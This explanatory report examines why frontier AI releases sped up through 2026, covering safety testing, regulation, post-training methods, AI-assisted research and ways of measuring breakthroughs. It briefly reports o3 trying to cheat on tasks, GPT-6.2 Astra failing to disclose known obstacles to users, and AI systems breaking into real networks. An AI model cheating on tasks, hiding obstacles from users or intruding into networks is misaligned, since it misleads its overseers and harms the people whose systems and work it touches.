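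OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Some tests had also used checkpoints, versions of a model saved before training ends. A former employee called this bad practice, but OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models.

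OpenAI's system card for o3, a safety document published with the model five days after the newspaper's report, partly supports the critics. METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, tested o3 and the smaller o4-mini in 15 days, which was long enough to catch o3 trying to cheat in about 1% of its attempts at tasks. But METR warned that testing a fully trained model can give only limited assurance, and asked for tests during development as well.

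However, the six months for GPT-4 cover all of OpenAI's preparation, including further training, while the 15 days cover only one outside group's access. Safety testers could also apply for access to o3 as soon as it was announced, almost four months before its release. Most of the evidence for less thorough testing therefore comes from the people who did the testing, not from the dates.

Outside groups now test OpenAI's early checkpoints. Because this work starts before a model is finished, it can shorten the wait before release without shortening the tests. But even cutting GPT-4's seven-month wait to zero would have brought OpenAI's later releases forward by only seven months in total, enough for about one extra flagship model at the company's 2023 pace. That one-time gain cannot explain why the average gap between OpenAI's releases kept falling until 2026.

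### What delays a release

Companies need chips to serve a model as well as to train it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Altman said the company had run out of graphics chips, so only subscribers to its most expensive plan got the model at first. Most other paying customers waited about a week. In September 2026, OpenAI was again gathering a large amount of computing capacity for a launch, according to 钛媒体's *模型发布当天就过时*.

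European rules have so far delayed releases in Europe more than elsewhere. Bard reached the European Union in July 2023, almost four months after Americans could use it, because the Irish privacy regulator had questions. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next image-reading Llama models there, citing unpredictable regulation. Such decisions do not change a model's first release date, the date that databases record. The AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for risks, could affect that date too if companies prefer to launch everywhere at once.

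In 2026, a US executive order asked companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In July, Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* said the only important question about a new language model had lately been whether the administration would let anyone use it. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the tests take or what happens when a model fails.

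On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By November, the White House had asked officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report to it informally. This raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Political considerations could then delay or speed up a release.

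Companies also held models back themselves. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (August 2026) wrote that the frontier seemed almost paused. Anthropic and OpenAI had both withheld models after AI systems broke into real computer networks, and OpenAI had paused some development. Siegler also allowed for less noble reasons, such as a shortage of compute or a wish to cut spending before going public.

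### The fast releases of September 2026

The pause was short. 钛媒体's *AGI，真的来了？* reports that on 18 August OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level of its cybersecurity scale, and that it released the model 16 days later. Anthropic, Meta and Google released models in the same week, so some of September's rush may have been a backlog from August. Altman's explanation, that people were back from their summer holidays, also suggests a temporary cluster of launches more than faster development.

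Later that month, before OpenAI's developer conference, Altman said it was the first time he could remember the company having too much to launch. His remark suggests faster development, but it was also good publicity. 新智元 attributes the pace to AI's growing share of the work at Anthropic. The outlet inferred this from Anthropic's figures, and the company did not give it as a reason for its launch dates.

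Most of that week's models were modest updates. Faro counted only GPT-6 Astra as a new model. Zhen Lu, chief executive of the cloud company Runpod, said that companies had to keep promoting themselves to be noticed. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to appear active.

Price gave developers another reason to release new models. Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40% less than Opus 5, released two months earlier, and Last Week in AI's *5 new models, 9 misalignment incidents, some Dots* (2026) lists price among the main selling points of the late-September models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, another cheaper model, on 28 September, and OpenAI followed with GPT-6.1 Sol a day later. Kahn had already described in 2024 how companies have to compete on price when their models are about equally good. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune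 (2026) that cheap rivals were also forcing the leaders to spend more on each new generation for an advantage that soon disappears. Competition can therefore lead companies to release cheaper models often and to invest more in better ones, but only the better models advance the frontier.

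## How one trained model becomes several releases

Developers can release cheaper models and modest updates without another large training run. They can train a base model to follow instructions or to reason, transfer its abilities to smaller models, add support for images or speech, and keep releasing improved versions. OpenAI and DeepSeek have published figures for some of these steps, and each of those steps took less than 5% of the computation used for pretraining.

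### Instruction tuning

A base model continues text, which is often not what the user wants. In reply to a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories. Instruction tuning trains the model to do what the user asks. At OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did this in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

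1. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to reproduce them.
2. For 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. The team used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers.
3. The main model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the step-one model limited how much it could exploit the reward model's mistakes.

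The reward model learns from pairs of answers. If it gives the score r_w to the answer that the contractor preferred and r_l to the other, its loss for that pair is

−ln σ(r_w − r_l),

where σ is the logistic function. When the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, σ(2) is about 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13. When it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training changes the reward model much more.

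Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The comparisons used prompts like those OpenAI's customers sent. The tuned models did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some academic benchmarks. The first step took about 4 × 10^20 FLOP and the third about 5 × 10^21, together less than 2% of GPT-3's pretraining compute.

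### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answers, so training needs neither contractors nor a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1*, a paper from the company of the same name, describes how this works for a model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model writes 16 answers, and each answer gets a reward r. Its advantage A compares that reward with the rewards of the whole group:

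A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation.

Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

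*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. The model also began to mix English and Chinese in its reasoning, and it remained weak at writing. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, by alternating the training used for R1-Zero with training on readable examples.

### Distillation into smaller models

Large models are expensive to run, so a developer can use distillation, which means training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) pointed out that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative too. For example, an image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times higher than the one it gives to a carrot.

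The difficulty is that such small probabilities have little effect on training. The method therefore makes them larger. A network produces a raw score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. Distillation divides the scores by a number T, the temperature, before the conversion:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Suppose the teacher's scores for three answers are 10, 5 and 0. At the normal temperature of 1, the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.005%. At a temperature of 5, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student can learn much more from the second and third answers.

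The student processes the same example at the same temperature and produces its own probabilities, q_i. The loss combines its distance from the teacher with its error on the correct answer:

loss = (1 − w) × T² × (−Σ_i p_i ln q_i) + w × (−ln s).

Here s is the student's probability for the correct answer at a temperature of 1, and w is a weight, usually small. A higher temperature shrinks the effect of the first part by a factor of roughly T², and multiplying by T² offsets this. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

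Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. The teacher made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 with ordinary training but only 74 when it also learned from the teacher at a temperature of 20.

For a language model, the possible answers are all the tokens that could come next. A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can use a simpler method and train the student on text the teacher has generated. DeepSeek trained its small reasoning models this way.

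Leading developers now distil models routinely, according to Epoch AI. Meta used the much larger Behemoth to help train the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models, and released them while Behemoth was still in training. A large training run can therefore lead to releases before its own model is finished. Epoch AI also cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which the developer has to train only once, however many smaller models it distils from it.

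### Images, speech, longer texts and longer answers

Developers can also extend what a model takes in or produces. Meta made Llama 3.2 90B by attaching an image-reading component to an unchanged text model with 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's *All models*, a catalogue of current and withdrawn models, has 13 entries with GPT-4o in their names. Eight are for speech, such as transcription or live conversation, and two are for web search.

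A developer trains a model briefly on longer texts so that it can work with longer documents. DeepSeek extended V3's context limit first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. This took 119,000 GPU-hours, or 4.5% of the pretraining time, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

Some releases differ mainly in how much computation they use for each answer. OpenAI's catalogue describes o1-pro and o3-pro as versions of o1 and o3 "with more compute for better responses". Even so, o3-pro was the top model on the ECI for a time.

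### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The table follows the full-size models from GPT-3 to the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI offered to other companies in March 2023.

| Model | Date | How OpenAI made it | Compute of this stage (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Pretraining | 3 × 10^23 |
| InstructGPT | Paper in March 2022 | Instruction tuning of GPT-3 | 6 × 10^21 |
| code-davinci-002 | Early 2022 | Pretraining on text and code | Not published |
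| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | Instruction tuning of code-davinci-002 | Not published |
| text-davinci-003 | November 2022 | Improvement of text-davinci-002 | Not published |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Tuning for conversation | Not published |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | March 2023 | Improvement of text-davinci-003 for chat | Not published |

ChatGPT belongs to the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI (2022) says finished training in early 2022. A copy of OpenAI's model index on scuttle.klotz.me lists code-davinci-002 as the series' base model. OpenAI had not announced the series before ChatGPT, so customers had been using GPT-3.5 models for months without knowing it (AIwire, 2022).

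For ChatGPT, OpenAI used the same three steps as for InstructGPT, but with conversations in which contractors wrote both the user's and the assistant's lines. OpenAI had probably finished the base model at least eight months before it released ChatGPT. It released two other models built on that base in the meantime, and a fourth, after ChatGPT, in March 2023. OpenAI made these four releases from one base model in about a year, during the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

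The size of the GPT-3 family depends on which variants count. *The GPT-3 Family* lists more than 50 models, including small versions, search tools and research prototypes, though it seems to list a few twice. Counting only the largest base models gives two, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Adding the seven smaller GPT-3 models, which were trained separately, gives nine.

### From DeepSeek-V3 to R1 and its distilled models

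DeepSeek published the cost of most stages, measured in hours on Nvidia's H800 chips.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Models released | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and longer context | 2,783,000 | V3-Base | December 2024 |
| Instruction tuning | 5,000 | V3 | December 2024 |
| Reinforcement learning on V3-Base | 101,000 | R1-Zero | January 2025 |
| Example data and further training for R1 | 46,000 | R1 | January 2025 |
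| Distillation | Not published | Six smaller models | January 2025 |
| Updated post-training | Not published | V3-0324 and R1-0528 | March and May 2025 |

R1-Zero and R1 together took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.5% of the GPU-hours used for pretraining. By DeepSeek's figures, the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero alone took less than 4% of the pretraining GPU-hours, whereas Epoch AI had estimated that it took a fifth of the pretraining compute. All of these figures leave out earlier experiments, including those DeepSeek ran on a 30-billion-parameter model before it trained R1.

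DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3, but R1 took longer than that to develop. DeepSeek had already used an early R1-type model to improve V3's reasoning, so it had a working reasoning model before V3 came out.

For the distilled models, DeepSeek started from four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters. It trained each of them two or three times on the same 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems. Even if every example had reached the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the largest student would have needed at most

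6 × (7 × 10^10) × (3 × 800,000 × 32,768) ≈ 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP,

about 1% of V3's training compute.

The DeepSeek-V3 family had at least 12 models by the end of May 2025. Without the distilled models, whose parameters came from Alibaba and Meta, there are six, and only one is a base model. Careless records can make the base model's single training run look like several. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, lists V3-0324 with the same 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million GPU-hours as the original V3, so adding up the compute of both models would count the run twice.

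### Updates to a running service

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can replace it without asking customers to install anything. After ChatGPT's release, OpenAI updated gpt-3.5-turbo regularly and kept fixed versions for customers who preferred them. Each fixed version remained available for at least three months after its successor appeared, according to Geeky Gadgets' *OpenAI models*.

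A service also gives its developer data and feedback for the next version. All 31,000 prompts in the last step of InstructGPT's training came from users of OpenAI's API. OpenAI had notified them on its test page that it could use their data to train further models. With ChatGPT, OpenAI asked users to report bad answers and said it planned regular updates. A developer that only publishes a paper gets much less of this information.

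Keeping old models running occupies chips and staff, so frequent releases lead to frequent withdrawals. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it would replace 12 older models with three new ones in January 2024. Its catalogue now includes more than 60 models that it has shut down or marked for withdrawal. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April 2026, and 新智元 reports that OpenAI planned to remove it from ChatGPT on 14 October, less than six months later.

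New releases create some work for customers. Some requests that worked with Claude Opus 5 produce an error with Opus 5.5, and instructions written for one model can make the next one perform worse. But updating can also save money. In an Anthropic demonstration, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 cut the cost of handling a support request from 2.45 to 2.02 cents, and rewriting the instructions lowered it further to 1.83 cents.

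### Shorter cycles without a new base run

Post-training takes less time than pretraining, as well as less compute. DeepSeek pretrained V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 chips. The main training for R1-Zero and R1 took about 12 days on a quarter as many chips, and would have taken about three days on the whole cluster. A developer can also post-train one base model while it pretrains the next, so releases can continue during a long pretraining run.

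The gains can be large for the compute involved. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1, which probably shares its base model. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of graduate-level science questions and o1 scored 77%, partly because o1 spends longer on each answer. Epoch AI thinks that using the same amount of compute for extra pretraining would have made almost no difference.

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a developer choosing this route for a flagship model. Matching the hundredfold growth between earlier GPT generations would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to Transformer. Instead, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its development probably still used more compute in total, since OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The smaller final training run made an earlier release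 possible.

OpenAI has since returned to larger runs, as Epoch AI expected. GPT-6 Astra's estimated compute is about two and a half times that of GPT-4.5. Post-training can therefore delay the next big run, but it doesn't seem to replace it.

Stanford HAI counted 19 notable models from OpenAI in 2025, the most of any organisation. That number is hard to explain without post-training, because the count lists post-trained models separately. OpenAI's releases that year included o3, o3-pro and several versions of GPT-5. OpenAI does not disclose which models share a base, so the number of large training runs behind the 19 is unknown.

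### AI's help with research

AI could also shorten the cycle by doing part of the research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led less than 1% of its research and development work in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. At OpenAI, AI agents were working 3.1 times as many days in total as human researchers by mid-August, though an agent may achieve much less in a day than a person.

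Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. Anthropic's August risk report comes closer, saying that AI has made the company's research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The gain may be limited partly because experiments still have to wait for chips. In the rough formula Tadepalli used, doubling the research workforce without adding compute speeds up progress by only 46% (2^0.55 ≈ 1.46).

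By Segreto's count, Anthropic's average gap between releases fell from 116 days in 2024 to 29 in the first half of 2026. Doubling the speed of research would explain only a fall to 58 days. AI assistance also fits the timing poorly, because the gap had already fallen to 55 days in 2025, before Claude led 1% of the work. Claude was already helping with code that year, though, so AI may have contributed to the first fall. AI's help could more easily explain the smaller fall in the average gap between Opus models, from 86 to 57 days during 2026.

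Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, suggested in June 2026 that even weak self-improvement should make developers release models faster, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be doing so. SwiftAlerts checked this against release dates. Over the previous four quarters, Anthropic had made six major releases, OpenAI five, Google four, DeepSeek two and Meta none. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023 and OpenAI's had more than doubled, but SwiftAlerts found no sustained rise at the other three.

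The pattern is weak evidence for Mollick's explanation. He had noticed it before he proposed the test, so the same releases could hardly count against his explanation. OpenAI and Google differ by only one release, and Google's rate rose in the spring of 2026. SwiftAlerts itself points out that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same result. Rivalry and the shift to post-training could too. A better test would compare how long similar projects take with and without AI.

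Before 2025, AI could do much less of this work. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus could handle tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step in a research project, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Models took over some routine parts of post-training earlier. For R1's reward model, DeepSeek had V3 compare pairs of answers, four times per pair, and kept 66,000 pairs. OpenAI had paid contractors to make such comparisons for InstructGPT. Using models for this work probably saved time on individual releases, but the number of main releases from six leading developers had already grown from two in 2020 to 22 in 2024. That growth came mostly from new companies entering and from each base model leading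 to more releases.

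## Why it is hard to say which releases were breakthroughs

A count of releases gives GPT-4 the same weight as a small update. Measuring whether important models came out more often requires deciding which models were important, and researchers have no agreed definition of a breakthrough. People use at least five tests: whether a release set a benchmark record, improved on the earlier trend by an unusual amount, influenced later models, used more training compute than its rivals, or had a large effect on the public and the economy.

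### Five tests applied to six releases

| Release | Benchmark record | Jump over the earlier trend | Later influence | Compute rank | Public or economic effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Yes, on ImageNet | 3 to 6 years of progress | Very large | Among the largest | Small outside research |
| Transformer | Yes, in translation | Two BLEU points; no measured trend | Very large | Far from the largest | Almost none at first |
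| GPT-3 | Yes on LAMBADA, no on HellaSwag | Too few earlier points on one scale | Large | Largest of 2020 | Moderate, through the API |
| ChatGPT | No published results | None known | Large, mainly on products | Reused an existing base model | Very large |
| GPT-4 | Yes, on most tests | None on the scale used below | Large | Largest so far | Large |
| o1 | Yes, in mathematics and on the ECI | Half a year to two years | Large | Unknown | Moderate |

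Some of these verdicts are rough, especially those in the last column, but none of the six releases passes every test. The Transformer changed how nearly all later language models worked, but few people outside the field noticed it. By contrast, ChatGPT attracted a million users in five days with a model that differed little from ones OpenAI already sold.

Compute rank seems the weakest of the five measures. The Transformer used thousands of times less compute than AlphaGo Zero, which came out a few months later. Grok-3 used about nine times as much compute as any known model before it, yet Epoch AI gives it an ECI score of 139, while o1, which was already on sale, scores 143.

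Influence is a better test but takes years to apply. In 2017 the visible result of the Transformer was a better translation score. BERT and ChatGPT were both built on it, but they came 16 months and more than five years later. Any list of influential models therefore has fewer recent entries, even if developers are releasing important models as fast as ever. The delay varies, though, and DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after o1-preview and reasons in a similar way to o1. Credit can also be hard to assign to one release, since AlexNet used a type of network from the 1980s and o1 built on a prompting method from 2022.

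The public effect of a release depends on price and access as well as the model. Private investment in generative AI jumped in 2023, but GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, so the yearly figures cannot separate their effects.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has a more exact way to look for sudden progress. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record with what the earlier trend predicted:

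jump in years = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record.

Suppose the old record of 600 units was set five years ago, and records had been rising by two units a year. A new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, made in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

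AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* examines error rates in the ImageNet contest. The best top-5 error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% using only the contest's own images. The size of the jump depends on how one measures progress. Cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is probably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so AI Impacts also tried the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate.

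| Measure of progress | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3 years |
| Natural logarithm of the error rate | 0.089 | 0.453 | 4 years |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6 years |

AlexNet is therefore not a substantial jump on any of the three scales. Counting the team's 15.3% entry, which used extra training images, would raise the highest figure only to seven years.

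This result is fragile because the contest was only two years old, so the earlier trend is based on just two winners. If the 2011 winner's error had been 27% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's jump would have been about 10 years on the logarithmic scale and 14 on the reciprocal one. The organisers changed some categories between the two contests, which could easily have shifted the error by that much. AI Impacts describes the shape of the earlier curve as entirely ambiguous.

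The ten-year threshold is also very high for AI. At the pace before April 2024, ten years of progress on the ECI would be about 83 points, more than twice the gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. AI Impacts wanted one standard for many technologies, including ships and cotton gins. It deliberately looked for cases that might contain large jumps, so its *Discontinuous progress investigation* treats the frequency of such jumps in the collection as a loose upper bound on their frequency in similar technologies.

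The same formula is unreliable for GPT-4 because two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, cannot establish a trend. METR, the nonprofit that tested o3, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Epoch AI lists 0.04 minutes for GPT-2, though the true figure could be anywhere from zero to 0.13, then 0.15 for GPT-3 and 5.4 for GPT-4. The horizon doubled 1.9 times in the seven months between the full GPT-2 and GPT-3. At that pace, the 5.2 doublings from GPT-3 to GPT-4 should have taken a year and a half. They took 2.8 years, which makes GPT-4 more than a year late by this test.

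There is more data for o1, but the size of its jump depends on which trend it is compared with. The preview version scored 5.8 ECI points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had set the record twelve weeks earlier. The record had risen by about three points a year since GPT-4, and at that rate the preview was 1.7 years ahead of trend. But that rate is low because GPT-4 had been unusually far ahead and the record then barely moved for a year. At the rate of 8.3 points a year in Epoch AI's longer series, the preview was half a year ahead.

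### More attempts produce more records

Some records would occur even if models never improved. Suppose that developers make n attempts, all equally good on average, with scores that vary by chance. Each attempt is as likely as any other to be the best, so the latest one has a probability of 1/n of beating all the earlier ones. Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, gives the expected number of records:

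1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58.

The first attempt always counts as a record. Ten attempts produce 2.9 records on average and a hundred produce 5.2. These averages are the same for any distribution of scores, as long as ties are impossible.

Without improvement, records become rare. The first 10 attempts produce 2.9 records on average, and the next 90 add only 2.3. More attempts per year partly offset this, because the chance that a given year contains the best result so far equals that year's share of all attempts to date. Stanford HAI's newer count lists 609 notable models from 2014 to 2023, including 119 from 2023. If all 609 had been equally good on average, 2023 would have had a 20% chance of containing the best one, compared with 10% if the number of models per year had stayed constant. The mathematician Yang devised this model to explain how often Olympic records are broken.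 Krug reports that the number of athletes grew too slowly to explain this, so other researchers added a trend of improvement.

Franke, Wergen and Krug (2010), in *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend*, analysed that case. If each attempt is better than the previous one by an average amount c, the chance of a record no longer falls towards zero. For scores that follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the chance that attempt n sets a record is

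(1 − e^(−c)) ÷ (1 − e^(−nc)),

with c measured in units of the distribution's scale. Let c be 0.1, which is about 8% of the standard deviation. Ten attempts then produce 3.3 records on average, barely more than without a trend, but a hundred produce 12 instead of 5. From then on, about one attempt in ten sets a record, so the number of records grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

Climate researchers use such calculations to separate warming from chance. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures* (Wergen, Hense and Krug, 2012) reports that a typical European weather station had 17 daily heat records a year between 1976 and 2005, five of them because of warming. For AI, improvement explains a larger share. Epoch AI found 17 ECI records among 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, while chance alone would have produced between five and six. Many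 of the 149 were small models that nobody expected to set a record. Leaving them out would lower the number expected from chance and strengthen the case for improvement.

The number of records is a poor measure of how much models improved, since a developer can split one improvement across several releases. Some models also score so close to the record that new results can change whether they set it. Claude Fable 5 fell just short of the ECI record in June 2026, but after new results changed the scores, it was 0.8 points above the previous best in Epoch AI's September data.

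### Saturated benchmarks and selected scores

A benchmark can also make a large improvement look small. Once a model has scored 93% on MMLU, no later model can gain more than seven points, whereas GPT-4 gained 11 over the previous record. Which ImageNet entry seems most important also depends on the milestone one chooses. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* lists AlexNet as the first entry to beat a beginner and ResNet as slightly better than its benchmark for the best people, after which progress was slower.

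Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and rated 29 of them as highly saturated, meaning that the scores of the best models were too close to separate reliably. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = gap ÷ standard error of the gap.

A value near 1 means the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated. Of the benchmarks over five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those under two years old, but this difference was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to reduce saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

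The figure of 29 depends on a cautious assumption. The team calculated uncertainty using the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating the results. If a benchmark has 400 questions and the first model scores 90% and the fifth 87%, the saturation index is 0.92 (very high) with the square root but 0.17 (low) with all 400 questions. The ranking of benchmarks barely changes between the two methods, but only 18% of them stay in the same category. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

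Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 rating points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points above the true value on average. Real versions differ in quality, so some of the gain from testing many of them is genuine, but the published score still tends to be too high.

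Developers can also benefit from training on data from the site. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a test with similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training might make the model more useful for such conversations, but the higher win rate is weak evidence of a general advance. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on the site. They disclosed this and said their experience of submitting models had prompted the study.

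### Faster progress after 2024

Another approach is to look for a change in the overall rate of progress instead of assessing single releases. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the 17 ECI records, using the meeting point that gave the best fit. In this fit, the record rose by 8.3 points a year until 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after that.

| Quantity | Best estimate | 90% interval |
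|---|---|---|
| Points per year before the change | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Points per year after the change | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the change | April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The two lines scored 47.0 on the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, and a single straight line scored 50.4. The two lines also did better in about 80% of Epoch AI's resamples of the data. METR's time horizons gave a similar result, with growth 40% faster from October 2024. The early ECI scores are the weakest part of the evidence, and Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023.

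The date is slightly too early for the usual explanation of the change, the arrival of reasoning models. The interval ends in August 2024, and o1-preview came out in September. But the two lines had to meet, so the fit could only approximate a sudden jump by starting the steeper line earlier.

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve, including one with separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models. It fitted each curve to earlier data on four measures and checked how well the curve predicted later results. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning programs for unusual problems.

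The separate lines did best overall on the first three measures. Reasoning models showed an immediate jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data don't show whether progress changed suddenly or gradually.

An update from September 2026 put the rates on the ECI at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line was 4.7 points above the line for other models, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Epoch AI counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, so the comparison is partly between an earlier and a later period. Epoch AI also starts the line for other models at GPT-4, whose large lead makes the progress that followed look slow. The longer series reduces this second problem and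 still shows an acceleration.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Alternatively, the data may cover too short a period to show a change, since they include only about a year before reasoning models appeared. The three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. Progress in other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

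### Separating progress from release frequency

More frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose the best score rises by 12 points in each of two years. In the first year, developers release one model, on the last day, that is 12 points better than the previous best. In the second, they release a model every month, each one point better than the last. The best available score is flat for almost all of the first year and climbs steadily through the second, so a trend line fitted to each year would show a large acceleration.

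To avoid this, Epoch AI also drew a straight line from each record to the next and read off a value for every day. In the example, the line rises by one point a month in both years. Each day also counts equally, so a month with five releases has no more influence on the fit than a month with none. However, the line includes scores that no model on sale had reached yet. For the ECI, the main conclusions were the same with and without this correction, so the faster releases described earlier do not explain the acceleration.

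### Minor releases and large totals

By late 2026, some commentators thought that releases had become routine. A November article in 钛媒体 calls this "release inflation". Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about two months, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. According to the article, every launch has the same demonstrations of slides, spreadsheets and code, and the same claims of better reasoning at a lower price, while ordinary users notice less and less difference.

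One example is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The developer Theo Browne asked the model to rewrite a large programming tool to make it faster. After seven days, the tool was 56% slower, and four more days with clearer instructions brought no progress. In OpenAI's own tests, the model failed to tell the user about a known obstacle in 22% of cases, twice the rate of its predecessor. Yet it was also the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult reasoning test, and it cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. One failed project is weak evidence about the average user's experience, but it does show that a model can set a benchmark record and still do worse on some tasks.

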